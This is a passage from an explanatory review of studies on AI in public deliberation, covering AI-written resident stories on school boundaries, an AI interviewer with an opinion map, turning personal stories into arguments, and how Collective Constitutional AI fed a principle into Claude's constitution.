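On a five-point scale, parents gave the people behind the experience-heavy stories an average of 3.72 for respect and 3.64 for trust, compared with 3.29 and 3.26 for those behind the opinion-heavy stories. They also gave the people behind the mixed stories a higher average for respect, 3.77, than those behind the opinion-heavy ones. But the type of story had no significant effect on parents' positions on school boundaries, or on whether they thought more about their own family or the community. With about 50 people per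 group, the experiment could have missed a small effect.

Overney and colleagues report significant differences only in comparisons with the opinion-heavy stories. This gives no reason to think that an AI-written story earns more respect than a resident's own words, so a city with only a few dozen accounts might do just as well by publishing excerpts from them.

The parents gave these ratings before they learned that an AI had written the stories. Many didn't mind when the researchers told them, because the stories still seemed realistic. Several were upset, especially those who had read the experience-heavy or mixed stories, and valued the stories less as a result. Some of the trust may therefore have depended on believing that the narrator was a real person. In interviews, residents of the district itself were mostly content with the use of AI because there was so much material and people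 had reviewed it. One parent was still uneasy, saying "we've just created an avatar parent."

The interviews also show that telling a story doesn't guarantee a fair hearing. A member of school staff discounted a student's account because students "may or may not be able to enunciate". That could be a fair point about one account, but using it to discount students in general comes close to what Fricker calls testimonial injustice.

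### Hearing the people who disagree

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) kept real speakers and their voices. An AI interviewer talked to people for about 45 minutes about their lives and their views on the minimum wage, race and gender in hiring, and whether employers should favour domestic workers. Another model picked out relevant experiences and predicted how strongly each person would support a given policy.

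Users of the system voted on a proposal and then saw a map of the interviewees, arranged by predicted support and by how relevant their experiences were. They had to open three profiles with different positions, where they could read excerpts and listen to recordings. Finally, they saw the group's decision.

In an experiment, all 181 participants encountered decisions that went against their preferences. Those who had explored the map saw the process as more legitimate than the others did, trusted it more and said they understood other people better. They did not consistently become more curious about other people or more willing to talk to them, and some came away more aware of their divisions.

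Users voted before they heard the stories, so the stories helped people accept a decision but couldn't affect it. A developer could use the same design to make raters feel better about rules it had already chosen. If the developer showed the stories before the vote, or let people change their votes afterwards, the stories could affect the result.

### Turning a story into an argument

Sharoff proposes using language models to turn personal stories into arguments. This addresses a different problem, that a public body may not respond to a story at all. For example, an official who can't act on a description of a bad job interview may be able to act on a proposal to restrict what employers ask. Sharoff argues that people with direct experience need to inform decisions about their lives, even when experts know more about the technical or legal consequences.

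Turning a story into an argument keeps its themes but drops most of its scenes. The opinion-heavy versions in the experiment on school boundaries did much the same and drew about 0.4 points less respect and trust, so arguments made from stories might too. In the interviews, every resident related to something in the scenes, but they disagreed sharply about the themes, which would make up most of a translated story. Some opponents of new boundaries accepted that the events were real but rejected the conclusions.

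But these readers were parents and other members of a school community. Officials who have to justify a decision in writing might respond better to an argument, and none of these experiments tested that.

A translation may also add a conclusion the speaker never drew. Ruth said she told an employer about her epilepsy and then heard nothing. A model could turn this into "Employers should not ask about health before making an offer," but she didn't say that anyone had asked, and she may not want a new law. Letting her correct the draft, as moral graph elicitation lets participants correct their cards, would catch this.

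Institutions can also simplify their own language. Sharoff describes an EU-funded project that uses models to simplify official documents for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants. Between 92% and 96% of the sentences the project examined from the European Parliament and the United Nations needed simplifying. Plainer documents would help more people take part, but wouldn't make officials more willing to listen to their stories.

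Some people may not want a model involved in either direction. In a study of 1,850 people in Germany that Sharoff cites, participants were less willing to join a discussion if AI helped to run it, especially if they were sceptical of AI. A public body that uses a model to translate every story by default could put off some of the people it hopes to include.

### What has reached a deployed model

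Part of *Collective Constitutional AI* has reached a product. The model that Huang and colleagues trained was an experiment, but according to Anthropic's 2024 model card for Claude 3, the company took a principle on respect for disability rights from this research and added it to Claude's constitution. The company decided which of the public's ideas to use.

The other methods are less directly connected to training. Bergman and colleagues produced rules and left open how developers should apply them. Klingefjord and colleagues left training to later work, though they wrote in 2024 that they were fine-tuning a model on a larger set of values. The systems built by Overney and colleagues and by Fulay and colleagues help people understand each other, and neither team set out to change how a chatbot answers.
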